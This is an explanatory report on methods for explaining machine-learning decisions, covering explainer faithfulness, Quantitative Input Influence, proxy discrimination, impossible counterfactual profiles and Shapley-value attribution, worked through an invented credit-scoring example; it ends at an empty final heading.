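# Explaining machine-learning decisions with a second algorithm: methods, faithfulness and cost

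## What the second algorithm is asked to do

Lenders, courts and hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate who will repay a loan, who may be arrested again and what illness a patient has. Such a model learns a pattern from past cases and applies it to new ones. It normally returns a score, or a yes or no, without reasons. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply the reasons, often by building a second algorithm that analyzes the model and produces an account of what it did. This report calls the model the decision system and the second algorithm the explainer.

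The usual example is a refused loan. Suppose an applicant has an income of $38,000, debts of $10,000 and one missed payment on her record, and also gives her postcode. These four facts are the inputs, often called features, to the lender's decision system. The system returns a refusal, and she asks why.

Suppose also that the system scores applicants by points, though she has no way of knowing this. It adds one point for every $1,000 of income and subtracts one for every $1,000 of debt. It subtracts six more for each missed payment, but only when debts exceed $5,000. It doesn't use the postcode. An applicant needs 25 points, and she has 38 − 10 − 6 = 22. Real credit models are far larger, but a reader can check any explanation of this invented one by hand.

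In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. She asked the firm to explain the assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how.

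Handing over the code would not meet that duty, except perhaps in the invented case, where the whole system fits in a few lines. The CJEU held that sending someone an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, paragraph 59 of the judgment also rules out a detailed step-by-step description. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that even a customer who received the source code, the weights and the training data would have nothing she could act on. Similarly, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a report by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, point out that people who want a human decision-maker's reasons don't ask for the signals in that person's neurons.

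The lender could instead give a global explanation, which describes how the model treats applicants in general. A local explanation concerns one decision, or a small group of similar ones. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a doctor explaining one patient's diagnosis without trying to teach the patient all she knows of medicine. Courts have not always required local explanations. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases. Such weights can mislead the recipient. For example, a second applicant with an income of $24,000, no debts and one missed payment has 24 points, and the system refuses him too. "Missed payments count against you" is true of the model in general and of the first applicant, but the second applicant's missed payment did not lower his score.

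### Three questions about one decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a description a person can understand of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. It should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced or determined the output. They turn this into three questions and require an explanation to answer at least one.

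The second algorithm can be asked to list the main factors in a decision in order of weight. Society often prescribes what a decision-maker must consider, such as a child's interests in a custody ruling, or must not consider, such as race in a prosecution, and the list makes it possible to check whether these rules were followed. For the loan applicant, debt lowered her score by ten points, the missed payment lowered it by six, and the postcode had no effect. Her income is harder to rank, because the 38 points it contributed are a lot compared with one applicant's income points and few compared with another's.

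One question for the second algorithm is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. With a clean record, the applicant would have had 28 points and received the loan. But an input can affect a decision without determining it. If she had earned only $30,000, the missed payment would still have taken six points off her score, but without it she would have had 20 points and still been refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this question is most helpful when an input has both proper and improper uses, such as race in college admissions.

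The second algorithm may be asked to check consistency by explaining why two similar-looking cases got different decisions, or why two different cases got the same one. A bank may properly rely on income, even decisively, but customers would have reason to distrust a bank that gave it much more weight in one case than in the next. If the applicant's neighbour has the same income and the same missed payment, but debts of $5,000 instead of $10,000, he gets 33 points. The $5,000 difference in debt changes the score by eleven points because the size of the debt also determines whether the missed payment counts. A plain list of factors would not show this link between the debt and the missed payment.

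One can answer all three questions by changing the system's inputs and watching the output, without following the computation inside. For this reason, Doshi-Velez and colleagues judged it technically feasible, in most cases, for AI to give the kind of explanation the law asks of people. They would require one only where the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing of an error has some use, and there is reason to suspect an error.

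### Keeping the explainer apart from the decision system

The main technical proposal in *Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation* is that regulators treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system. In a lending decision, *x* is an applicant's inputs, *y* is whether she would repay, and *ŷ* is the decision system's output. The designer of the decision system wants *ŷ* to match *y*, while the designer of the explainer must produce a human-readable rule *eₓ* that takes the same input *x* and gives an output *ỹ* that matches *ŷ*. The rule is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree at *x* and still agree after small changes to *x*.

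An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the decision it explains is wrong. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but an account of how the system reached it can still be accurate. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from that of a decision.

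Suppose the explainer produces the rule "refuse if income is under $41,000". This rule gives the right answer for the applicant's original application. The table shows what happens when a tester changes details of the application.

| Application | Decision system | Explainer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | Refuse (22 points) | Refuse |
| Income $36,000 | Refuse (20) | Refuse |
| Income $41,000 | Approve (25) | Approve |
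| Different postcode | Refuse (22) | Refuse |
| Debts $7,000 | Approve (25) | Refuse |
| No missed payment | Approve (28) | Refuse |

The rule and the system agree in four of the six cases. The rule is right about income but wrong about debt and the missed payment, so an applicant who trusted it would not learn that paying off $3,000 would have been enough. A better rule subtracts debts and $6,000 per missed payment from income, and refuses anyone left with less than $25,000. It matches the system in all six cases, yet it would refuse someone with an income of $30,000, no debts and one missed payment, whom the system approves. It is therefore faithful only for cases close to this applicant's. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept this limit, since they expect an explanation to carry over only to related situations. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, add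 that anyone given such an approximation must know where it stops holding, or it may mislead them.

The definition leaves open how small the changes must be. If the tester changes income and debts by no more than $1,000 each and leaves the rest alone, every variant of this application is refused, and the rule "refuse everyone" is perfectly faithful but useless. A test of local faithfulness must include some changes large enough to reverse the decision.

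Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected several benefits from the separation, the first being that companies could keep their trade secrets. To find out whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, an investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, that is enough of an explanation for the law. This test requires only black-box access, which lets the investigator choose inputs and see outputs. Internal access also lets them inspect the model's parameters and intermediate computations. Many explainers work without internal access, and some have to. Weld and Bansal give the example of image-recognition services that outsiders can query but not inspect. They also note that an explainer for an image model has to translate pixels into something people have words for, and without access to the model's inner representations, the terms it uses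 may have little to do with how the model works. This is mostly not a problem for loan applications, because their inputs already have names.

Trade secrets have turned out to be less safe than the proposal suggests. One explanation may reveal little, but Phillips and colleagues warn that many together could expose how a system works. Under the 2025 judgment, a firm that claims a trade secret must also show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. The race test has a gap too. Lenders may not ask for race, but another input, such as a postcode, can be a proxy for it, meaning that it carries the same information. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recognised this and concluded that someone must be allowed to collect the protected information to check that a system is not reconstructing it.

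They also expected separation to make faithfulness measurable. One can count how often the rule and the system agree and identify the cases where they disagree, as in the table. A regulator could then require a system to be explainable a certain proportion of the time, or in certain kinds of cases, and allow more complex logic in the few that need it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reach a similar view from studying language software. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Nearly every method would therefore fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, so they would ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

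The last expectation was that firms might come to specialise in explaining other firms' systems. This is technically possible, since Phillips and colleagues describe explainers as often being separate software that only needs to query the model.

### Faithful, persuasive and justified

A tester can count how often two algorithms' outputs agree. Faithfulness in the wider sense is the degree to which an explanation matches what the decision system computes. An explanation can agree with the system's outputs and still be unfaithful, because different computations may give the same answers. The Austrian case shows a cruder kind of failure, since it was unclear whether the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer was the one its profiling had produced. Mondaq reports the court's view that the firm had to explain the procedure behind the actual result, not some other score.

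Persuasiveness, which researchers also call plausibility, is a different property. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing about a prediction, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful. If a letter told the loan applicant that she had not been in her job long enough, most people would find that a sensible reason for refusal, even though the system never received her employment history.

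Careful reading would not expose such a letter if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it. They argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's work does not help either. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though every highlight was meaningless. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending. The company giving the explanation may also have an interest in the outcome, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a reasonable-sounding reason can steer people away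 from contesting a decision they ought to contest. Plausibility and faithfulness remain difficult to tell apart in practice, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good, but, as Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes, it need not describe how anyone reached it. The applicant may know that she lost six points for a missed payment without knowing whether missed payments predict default, or whether it is fair to count them only against people in debt. Górski thinks consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation, just as people want a judge's written reasons to cite facts and law, not to record the judge's passing thoughts. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026)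 instead applies justification to the use of the model on everybody. It requires developers and authorities to show that the model is reliable, and leaves the person affected to find the error in her own case. On either view, a justification cannot replace a faithful explanation, because grounds that played no part in the refusal give the applicant nothing to correct.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use a model people can read in the first place. Anyone who uses a separate explainer instead must choose what kind to build. It can measure how much the output moves when the inputs change, which suits a regulator who wants to know whether the postcode matters. It can imitate the decision system with a simpler model, as the income rule was meant to do. A related method searches for a change that would have reversed the decision, such as $3,000 less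 debt. Or the explainer can write reasons in words, which the applicant will find easiest to read. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that an explainer trained on reasons people have written will tend to produce plausible text that is not guaranteed to be faithful.

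## Measuring the influence of a single input

A regulator who wants to know whether a postcode affects a loan decision can change the postcode and run the decision system again. The result may depend on the new value she picks. For example, the applicant on $38,000 gets her loan if the regulator raises her income to $41,000, but not to $40,000. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, avoid this choice by drawing the new value at random from the population. They call the resulting change Quantitative Input Influence, or QII.

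### Redrawing one input

The analyst begins by choosing a quantity of interest, which is the aspect of the system's behaviour whose causes she wants to find. For the refused applicant, this could be her chance of approval. The analyst then replaces one of the applicant's inputs with the same input from a randomly chosen person, leaves the others alone, and works out the quantity again. The influence is the old quantity minus the new one:

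ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Q is the quantity of interest and X is a person's actual inputs. X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same inputs with input i replaced by Uᵢ, the value of that input for a second person drawn independently of the first.

In practice, the analyst uses the lender's records as the population. She copies each past applicant's debts into this applicant's form, runs the system each time and counts the approvals. Suppose half of the lender's applicants earn at least $41,000, 40% have debts of $7,000 or less, and 70% have never missed a payment.

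| Input redrawn | Values that get her approved | Chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $41,000 or more | 0.5 |
| Debts | $7,000 or less | 0.4 |
| Missed payments | None | 0.7 |
| Postcode | No value | 0 |

Her chance of approval is 0 with her actual record of missed payments and 0.7 after that record is redrawn, so the formula gives the input an influence of −0.7. The minus sign means that her actual record hurts her compared with a random one. Datta and colleagues also offer a version in which the quantity of interest is the chance that she gets the decision she actually got. Redrawing the input lowers that chance from 1 to 0.3, so its influence is 0.7. They describe this number as the probability that the input is pivotal, meaning that redrawing it changes the decision. The average of this probability over everyone in the data measures how much the system's decisions depend on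 the input.

Debt took ten points off her score and the missed payment only six, but QII ranks the missed payment as more influential because most other applicants have a clean record. It also ranks her income, which the points alone could not do. The drawback is that influence depends on the population as well as on the system. If only 10% of applicants had clean records, the missed payment's influence on her refusal would fall to 0.1, even if the system stayed the same.

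Redrawing one input at a time can also miss an input that matters. If the applicant's income were $30,000, she would be refused even with a clean record, so redrawing the missed payment alone would never change the decision, even though the missed payment would still lower her score. Datta and colleagues handle such cases by redrawing several inputs together and dividing the joint influence among them.

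The random draw suits the question of why the bank refused her when it approved others. To explain why it refused her but approved her neighbour, Datta and colleagues suggest replacing her values with his. With his debts of $5,000, she scores 38 − 5 = 33 points and gets the loan, because the system ignores a missed payment unless debts exceed $5,000.

QII needs black-box access and population data. A lender or a regulator can have both. An applicant who can only resubmit her own form can test particular changes but can't tell how common the new values are.

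### When two inputs go together

Datta and colleagues designed the independent redraw for inputs that are correlated with each other. Their example is a moving company that uses an automated system to choose its staff. The system's inputs include each applicant's gender and lifting ability. The male applicants can lift more on average, so both inputs are correlated with the hiring decisions. Which of them the system uses matters in US law, because an employer accused of discrimination may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

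Suppose ten people apply, and the system hires anyone who can lift 55 kg.

| | What the five applicants can lift (kg) | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 3 of 5 |
| Women | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | 1 of 5 |

The analyst takes the share of women hired, 20%, as her quantity of interest. When she redraws every woman's gender, some of the women are recorded as men, but their lifting ability doesn't change. The share hired stays at 20%, so gender has no influence. When she redraws lifting ability instead, each woman receives a value drawn from all ten applicants, four of whom can lift 55 kg, and the women's expected hiring rate rises to 40%. The analyst in the original example gets the same two results. Redrawing each input separately shows that the system uses lifting ability and not gender, even though gender and hiring are correlated.

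An analyst can also measure how an input affects the gap between men's and women's hiring rates. Here the gap is 40 percentage points. Redrawing lifting ability brings it to zero, because men and women then both have a 40% chance of being hired, while redrawing gender leaves it unchanged. The analyst still groups people by their actual gender, even when the system receives a redrawn one. US employment practice often compares groups by a ratio, and under the "80% rule" the women's hiring rate should be at least 80% of the men's. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the rates because the ratio becomes unstable when few people in either group succeed.

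What a zero means depends on the quantity measured. Suppose two of the five men and two of the five women could lift 55 kg. Redrawing lifting ability would leave the women's expected rate at 40%, so its influence on that rate would be zero, even though the system considers nothing else. The average probability of being pivotal avoids this problem, because it is 0.48 for lifting ability in both versions of the example and zero for gender. *Null importance* (2026), a paper on the different meanings of "no importance", sets a similarly strict standard, counting an input as causally irrelevant only if setting it to any of its possible values leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. An auditor who wants to show that a system ignores gender should therefore report how often gender is pivotal, as well as its effect on women's average rate.

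### Experiments on income and arrests

Datta and colleagues tried the method on two datasets about real people. The first, known as the adult dataset, comes from the US census, and their models used it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second comes from a US survey that followed people born between 1980 and 1984. The models used age, gender, race, region, smoking and drug use to predict whether someone had a history of arrests. These models were not in real use, but a lender might use similar predictions of income, and a police force might use similar predictions of arrests.

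They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs; a support vector machine, which can draw a curved boundary between two classes; a single decision tree; and a forest of many trees. They trained each model once with gender as an input and once without. The table gives the results for income.

| Model | QII of gender, with → without | Correlation of gender with the prediction | Measured disparity |
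|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.036 → 0 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.286 → 0.295 |
| Support vector machine | 0.044 → 0 | 0.220 → 0.218 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| Decision tree | 0.023 → 0 | 0.213 → 0.215 | 0.302 → 0.377 |
| Forest | 0.012 → 0 | 0.218 → 0.215 | 0.315 → 0.302 |

QII falls to zero in every row, as it must when the model doesn't receive the input. The correlation hardly changes, so an auditor who looked only at correlation could not tell the two versions of a model apart. The disparity figures change in no consistent direction. On the arrests data, too, they rose for two models and fell for two. The figures are also hard to interpret, because they are described as a ratio between the groups' rates in the paper's text but as a difference in its table. A higher figure would mean a smaller gap if it is a ratio, but a larger gap if it is a difference. Under either definition, removing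 gender from the logistic model did little to make its predictions for men and women more equal.

Datta and colleagues then looked for the inputs that contributed to the gap between the sexes. In the forest model for income, marital status contributed more than sex did. Redrawing marital status narrowed the gap by 0.09, and redrawing sex narrowed it by 0.07. Occupation, age, working hours and two measures of education each narrowed it by about 0.02. (The paper's text describes these influences as negative, but its formula would make them positive.) Redrawing "relationship", a person's position in the household, widened the gap by 0.09, and the paper does not explain why.

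They conclude that a classifier would be fairer without the inputs that widen the gap. The table gives a reason to doubt this. A redraw changes what a finished model receives, but a developer who drops an input normally trains a new model, which can get the same information from the other inputs. This is probably why the correlation with gender persisted after gender was removed.

On the arrests data, drug history had the most influence on individual predictions. Redrawing it widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, and redrawing smoking history widened it by 0.05. According to the paper, most inputs behaved this way, but its chart shows only these two, and redrawing race or sex narrowed the gap by 0.01. Using drug history therefore made this model's predictions for different races more equal, although a reviewer might have listed it as a suspect input because it is correlated with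 race. Knowing that an input is correlated with a protected characteristic is not enough to tell whether it widens or narrows a gap.

In another experiment, they planted discrimination to see whether QII would detect it. They gave everyone a random postcode, marked a fraction of the postcodes as discriminatory, and made the system reject every member of the protected group who lived in one. On the income data, the influence of gender rose almost in proportion to the fraction of discriminatory postcodes. The influence of marital status fell, because it could no longer change the result for women the rule had already rejected. The test shows that QII can detect a rule that uses gender directly, but not that it can detect a postcode standing in for gender, because random postcodes carry no information about who lives there.

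### Proxies and indirect influence

The moving company's system ignores gender but hires three in five men and one in five women. Zero influence shows that the system did not use gender, but women may still have been harmed, because lifting ability is a proxy for gender. The company may have a defence if the job requires people to lift 55 kg, but probably not if the heaviest box weighs 20 kg. QII can't determine whether using the proxy is justified. Datta and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic tool and leave that judgement to others, noting that most people accept standardized test scores in university admissions even though the scores may be proxies for several protected attributes.

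Lenders have to decide in advance which inputs to treat as proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites interviews and other research by Black and colleagues, who found that practitioners often keep red, yellow and green lists of variables and look for those highly correlated with a prohibited characteristic. It also criticises a US Federal Reserve definition under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with such a characteristic. A postcode that indicates both an applicant's race and local house prices would not count as a proxy under that definition. Whether the postcode counts could also depend on which outcome the lender is predicting.

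*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines an input as a proxy if, in some context, knowing its value allows someone to infer the protected characteristic. The definition does not refer to the outcome. For example, a postcode might reveal race only among applicants from one segregated city, and a correlation calculated over the whole country could miss this.

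Several inputs together can also reveal what none reveals alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) therefore measured proxies by training a model to predict the protected characteristic from all the other inputs. The experimenters then removed the input most correlated with that characteristic, retrained the model, and repeated this until its predictions were no better than chance. Strong proxies increased the risk of discrimination, especially when the past outcomes used for training were biased. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the greatest bias the experimenters introduced did not significantly change their measure of fairness.

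Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure how much a protected characteristic affects decisions through the inputs that reveal it. They edit those inputs so that the characteristic can't be inferred from them, run the trained model on the edited data and count how many decisions change. To edit a numerical input, they rank the members of each group by that input and give people of equal rank the same value. For two groups, this value is halfway between the originals.

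At the moving company, the weakest man lifts 35 kg and the weakest woman 15 kg, so both are recorded as lifting 25 kg. The other pairs become 35, 45, 55 and 65 kg. Nobody can now tell men from women by these figures, and the system hires two of each. It no longer hires the third-strongest man, and it hires the second-strongest woman instead. Two of the ten decisions have changed, so gender has an indirect influence of one-fifth, although its direct influence is zero.

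Adler and colleagues found a similar difference in a decision tree trained on the adult income data. An earlier method that randomizes inputs gave sex a consistency score of 1.0, meaning that the tree's predictions stayed the same. When Adler and colleagues edited the other inputs to hide sex, the score fell to 0.87. For race, the scores were 1.0 and 0.92. An auditor needs these figures to find out whether information about sex or race reached the decision through other inputs.

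The figures don't show who was harmed. A consistency of 87% means that 13% of predictions changed, and some of those changes may have favoured women and others men. Adler and colleagues also can't guarantee that the method removes all the influence, because it edits one input at a time and two edited inputs might together still reveal a person's sex.

An input can also have indirect influence even if the system never reads it. In an artificial test, Adler and colleagues made one input exactly twice another and trained a tree that used only the original. Randomizing the copy changed nothing, but hiding the information in it cut the tree's consistency to 0.53. The first result is more useful to an applicant who wants to know which entry on her form caused a refusal, since correcting the copy would not help her. Adler and colleagues criticise QII on related grounds. For the adult data, it ranks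 marital status first, relationship third and sex ninth, although marital status and relationship are both proxies for sex. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which inputs the model uses, but sex's ninth place is not evidence that the model treats women and men alike.

More recent work can separate the routes if the analyst knows how the inputs affect one another. *CAFÉ* (2025) tests whether a model still depends on an input it was supposed to forget. The tester supplies a diagram of causes and effects among the inputs, then changes the input once on its own and once with the changes it would cause in others. At the moving company, the second test would also reduce an applicant's lifting ability when his gender changed from male to female. The difference between the results shows how much influence passes through the other inputs. The tester can also let the change pass along a single route,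 to see whether the influence passes through lifting ability or something else. QII doesn't need this diagram, which is a considerable advantage when nobody agrees on what causes what.

### Impossible people

In the adult data, one value of "relationship" is husband. If the analyst redraws a husband's sex, the result is a female husband about one time in three, since 10,771 of the 32,561 people in the data are women. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, give the example of a medical classifier that has to assess pregnant men. Zick helped design QII, and the three name its reliance on cases outside the data as one of its two major drawbacks. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) gives the further examples of people who finished school before they were born and people who live in both Idaho and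 Los Angeles County.

A model learns from real cases, so its output for an impossible one is an unchecked guess. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates this with a forest trained on two inputs that nearly always rise and fall together. Shuffling one of them creates many combinations unlike any in the training data. The forest's predictions for these combinations are poor and can change a great deal, which can make an irrelevant input look important. Something similar may have contributed to the strange result for the relationship input in the income experiment, though Datta and colleagues did not test for it.

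A dishonest firm could also exploit impossible profiles. *Variable importance without impossible data* reports that an algorithm can discriminate against every real person and still be rated fair, because the rating depends partly on its predictions for invented people. A lender could hide discrimination against real women by building a system that treats impossible profiles, such as female husbands, generously.

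*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) offers the best defence of the independent redraw. It distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the algorithm. No intervention could make a person both female and a husband, but anyone can enter "female" and "husband" on the same form. The analyst wants to know how the algorithm responds to the entered values, so the combination does not have to exist in reality. She also does not need to know how sex, marriage and income affect one another in the world, only that the algorithm's inputs cause its output.

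Janzing and colleagues also show that considering only realistic combinations of inputs can give credit to an input the algorithm ignores. Suppose an algorithm has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. It returns the first and ignores the second, and its average output is one-half. If the analyst sets the second input to 1 and considers only people who really have that value, the first input is also 1, so the average output rises to 1 and the second input gets credit for the increase of one-half. If she sets the second input to 1 but draws the first independently, the average stays at one-half and the second input correctly gets no credit.

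Drawing only realistic replacement values can also hide an influence. If the analyst draws a new sex for a husband only from other husbands, she will always draw "male". His sex will then appear to have no influence on the decision, even if the system would have rejected him had he been recorded as female.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared the two approaches on loans from the online lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's inputs by importance using Shapley values, which divide influence among inputs that act together. They made one ranking with independent draws and another with draws that preserved the correlations. When they replaced as many as ten inputs with their average values, in order of rank, the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent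 draws.

This result supports independent draws for a refused applicant, but less strongly than it seems to. Setting one input to its average while leaving the rest unchanged is itself an independent intervention, and in a model that adds up weighted inputs, the independent ranking puts first the input for which this change helps the applicant most. The experiment confirms that the method finds the inputs the model uses, but not that applicants could change them one at a time.

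Chen and colleagues accept that draws which respect the correlations between inputs are better for other purposes, such as helping a biologist learn about a disease rather than about one model of it. In a simulated study of cancer drugs, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, explanations based on such draws identified more of the 40 than those based on draws that ignore the correlations. Giving credit to an unused input can also help an auditor. When they trained a model of mortality without body mass index, this approach still gave the index some importance because it was correlated with inputs the model did use. The same approach could flag a sensitive characteristic that a lender had left out, although they note that a simple check of correlations could do so too.

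Some methods still redraw the input's value but limit how far the new value can stray. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes three ways to do this and reports large improvements in identifying important variables. However, it counts a variable as important if that variable helped generate the data, so the results are stronger evidence of how the data arose than of what a particular lender's model uses.

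An analyst can also avoid inventing impossible people by using only the cases she has. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) introduces a forerunner of QII that counts how often two people in the data differ in only one input and receive different decisions. This requires near-identical pairs, and a dataset that Sliwinski and colleagues studied had none, so every input had an influence of zero. Their own measure compares a person with everyone else in the data and needs no access to the decision system, but they concede that it reveals little about people who have few others like them in the data.

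## Dividing influence among inputs that act together

Redrawing one input at a time often shows no influence. Datta and colleagues measured the influence of every input on the income predictions for 19,537 people in the adult dataset. For more than half of these people, every input scored zero because, although the model had used their data, no single change was likely to alter its prediction.

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who are old and have a high income. If a young man with a low income applies, replacing either his age or his income alone with a randomly drawn value still ends in a refusal, so both inputs get an influence score of zero. Datta and colleagues think it would be misleading to conclude that neither input matters, because changing both would get him the loan.

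### Redrawing several inputs at once

Their remedy begins with set QII, which is the influence of a group of inputs redrawn together:

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ)

S is the set of inputs being replaced, and Uₛ is the values of those inputs for a randomly chosen person. The new values all come from the same person, so they are consistent with each other. If S contains marital status and position in the household, the new values may describe a married husband or an unmarried daughter, but not an unmarried husband. They can still contradict inputs outside S, such as the applicant's sex.

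Suppose half the population is old, half has a high income, and age and income are unrelated. If the analyst redraws both inputs, the young man gets his loan a quarter of the time. The pair therefore has an influence of 1/4 on his refusal, although neither input has any alone.

Marginal QII is the amount that one input adds to a set:

ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S)

For the young man, income adds nothing if the analyst redraws it first, but adds 1/4 if the analyst redraws it after redrawing his age. To give income a single score, the analyst needs a way to combine these two figures.

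Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953 for a different problem, that of dividing revenue among people who earned it together. Imagine that they enter a room one at a time in a random order. Each receives whatever his or her arrival adds to the amount the group can earn. The Shapley value is the average of this payment over all possible orders. Datta and colleagues replace the people with inputs and the revenue with influence:

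φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [ι(P ∪ {i}) − ι(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n inputs, and P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order. In the young man's case, whichever input comes second adds 1/4, so each scores 1/8.

Now suppose the applicant is an old woman with a low income. The chance that her refusal flips is 1/2 if the analyst redraws only her income, 0 if only her age, and 1/4 if both.

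| | Added when income comes first | Added when age comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Age | −1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The minus sign means her age counted in her favor. The lender prefers older applicants and she already is one, so changing her age can only hurt her chances. If a letter listed the scores without their signs, age would appear to have a quarter of the influence, and she might think the lender had refused her for being old.

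The score of 3/8 is the average of the 1/2 that income adds when her age is kept as it is and the 1/4 it adds when her age is random. This score is harder to put into words, and it should not be read as her chance of approval with a random income, which is 1/2.

The points-based lender from the beginning of this report gives a more familiar example. The refused applicant has 22 points, with debts of $10,000 and one missed payment. Someone with the same income, debts of $5,000 and no missed payments has 33 points. If the analyst replaces the applicant's debts first, she gains all eleven points, because the missed payment then stops counting. If the analyst replaces her payment record first, she gains six points from that and five from the debts. On average, her debts account for eight of the eleven points and the missed payment for three. This is a reasonable way to divide the gap, but she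 couldn't learn from either figure that reducing her debts to $5,000 would close all of it.

### Why the Shapley value

Datta and colleagues defend this average over the many other possible ones by listing properties, or axioms, that a measure of influence should have. Symmetry requires two inputs to score the same if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither. Age and income meet this condition for the young man, but not for the old woman. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the influence of all the inputs together. For a single decision, that total is the share of the population who would get a different result. The old woman's scores add up to 1/4 because the lender approves a quarter of the population.

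Monotonicity requires that if an input adds at least as much to every set in one case as in another, its score must be at least as high in the first case. Datta and colleagues give the example of someone who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently greater effect on one application, the report on that application should show a higher score for gender. They cite H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem that the Shapley value is the only measure with all three properties.

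In place of monotonicity, Shapley's own proof required additivity and a score of zero for any input that never adds anything. Under additivity, if an analyst adds two quantities of interest, each input's score for the total must be the sum of its two separate scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still justifies Shapley values with this older set of axioms. Datta and colleagues say that additivity makes little intuitive sense for QII. For example, multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant would have to multiply every influence by the same constant, which they find difficult to justify.

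The objection has little practical effect. Efficiency already requires the total influence to grow by that constant, and the Shapley value is additive whichever axioms one uses to derive it. Additivity can even be useful, because when a forest averages the outputs of many trees, an input's score for the forest is the average of its scores for the trees.

Datta and colleagues also discuss the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power. It averages what an input adds to each set of the other inputs, weighting every set equally. The Shapley value instead gives each set size the same total weight. With two inputs, the two measures are identical. But if a decision changes only when the analyst replaces three inputs together, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf index of 1/4, so the Banzhaf scores add up to only 3/4.

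The difference grows with the number of inputs. With thirteen inputs, the effect of redrawing one on its own has a weight of 1/13 in its Shapley value but 1/4,096 in its Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index depends mostly on what the input adds to middle-sized sets. Datta and colleagues therefore think the Shapley value suits cases where even small sets may have large effects, and the Banzhaf index suits cases where large sets matter.

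Unlike Shapley values, the Banzhaf index guarantees that if an analyst merges two inputs, the combined input's score equals the sum of the original two. This is an advantage with the adult data, which record education twice, as a level and as a number. Under Shapley values, merging the two entries could change education's share of the influence.

Other axioms can lead to an entirely different measure. Sliwinski and colleagues start from six axioms and derive a measure that uses only the data. If someone blames his age for a refusal, they reason, finding older people whom the lender also refused should strengthen his case, and finding older people whom it approved should weaken it. They also require that no input have any influence, on average, when the other people's decisions are random. The resulting measure depends on the direction in which people with the same decision lie, and it can't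 show how the lender's system would respond to a particular change. Sliwinski and colleagues say that no one set of axioms is universally correct. The uniqueness theorem is therefore a good reason to use Shapley values only if one already wants efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity.

### Mr X

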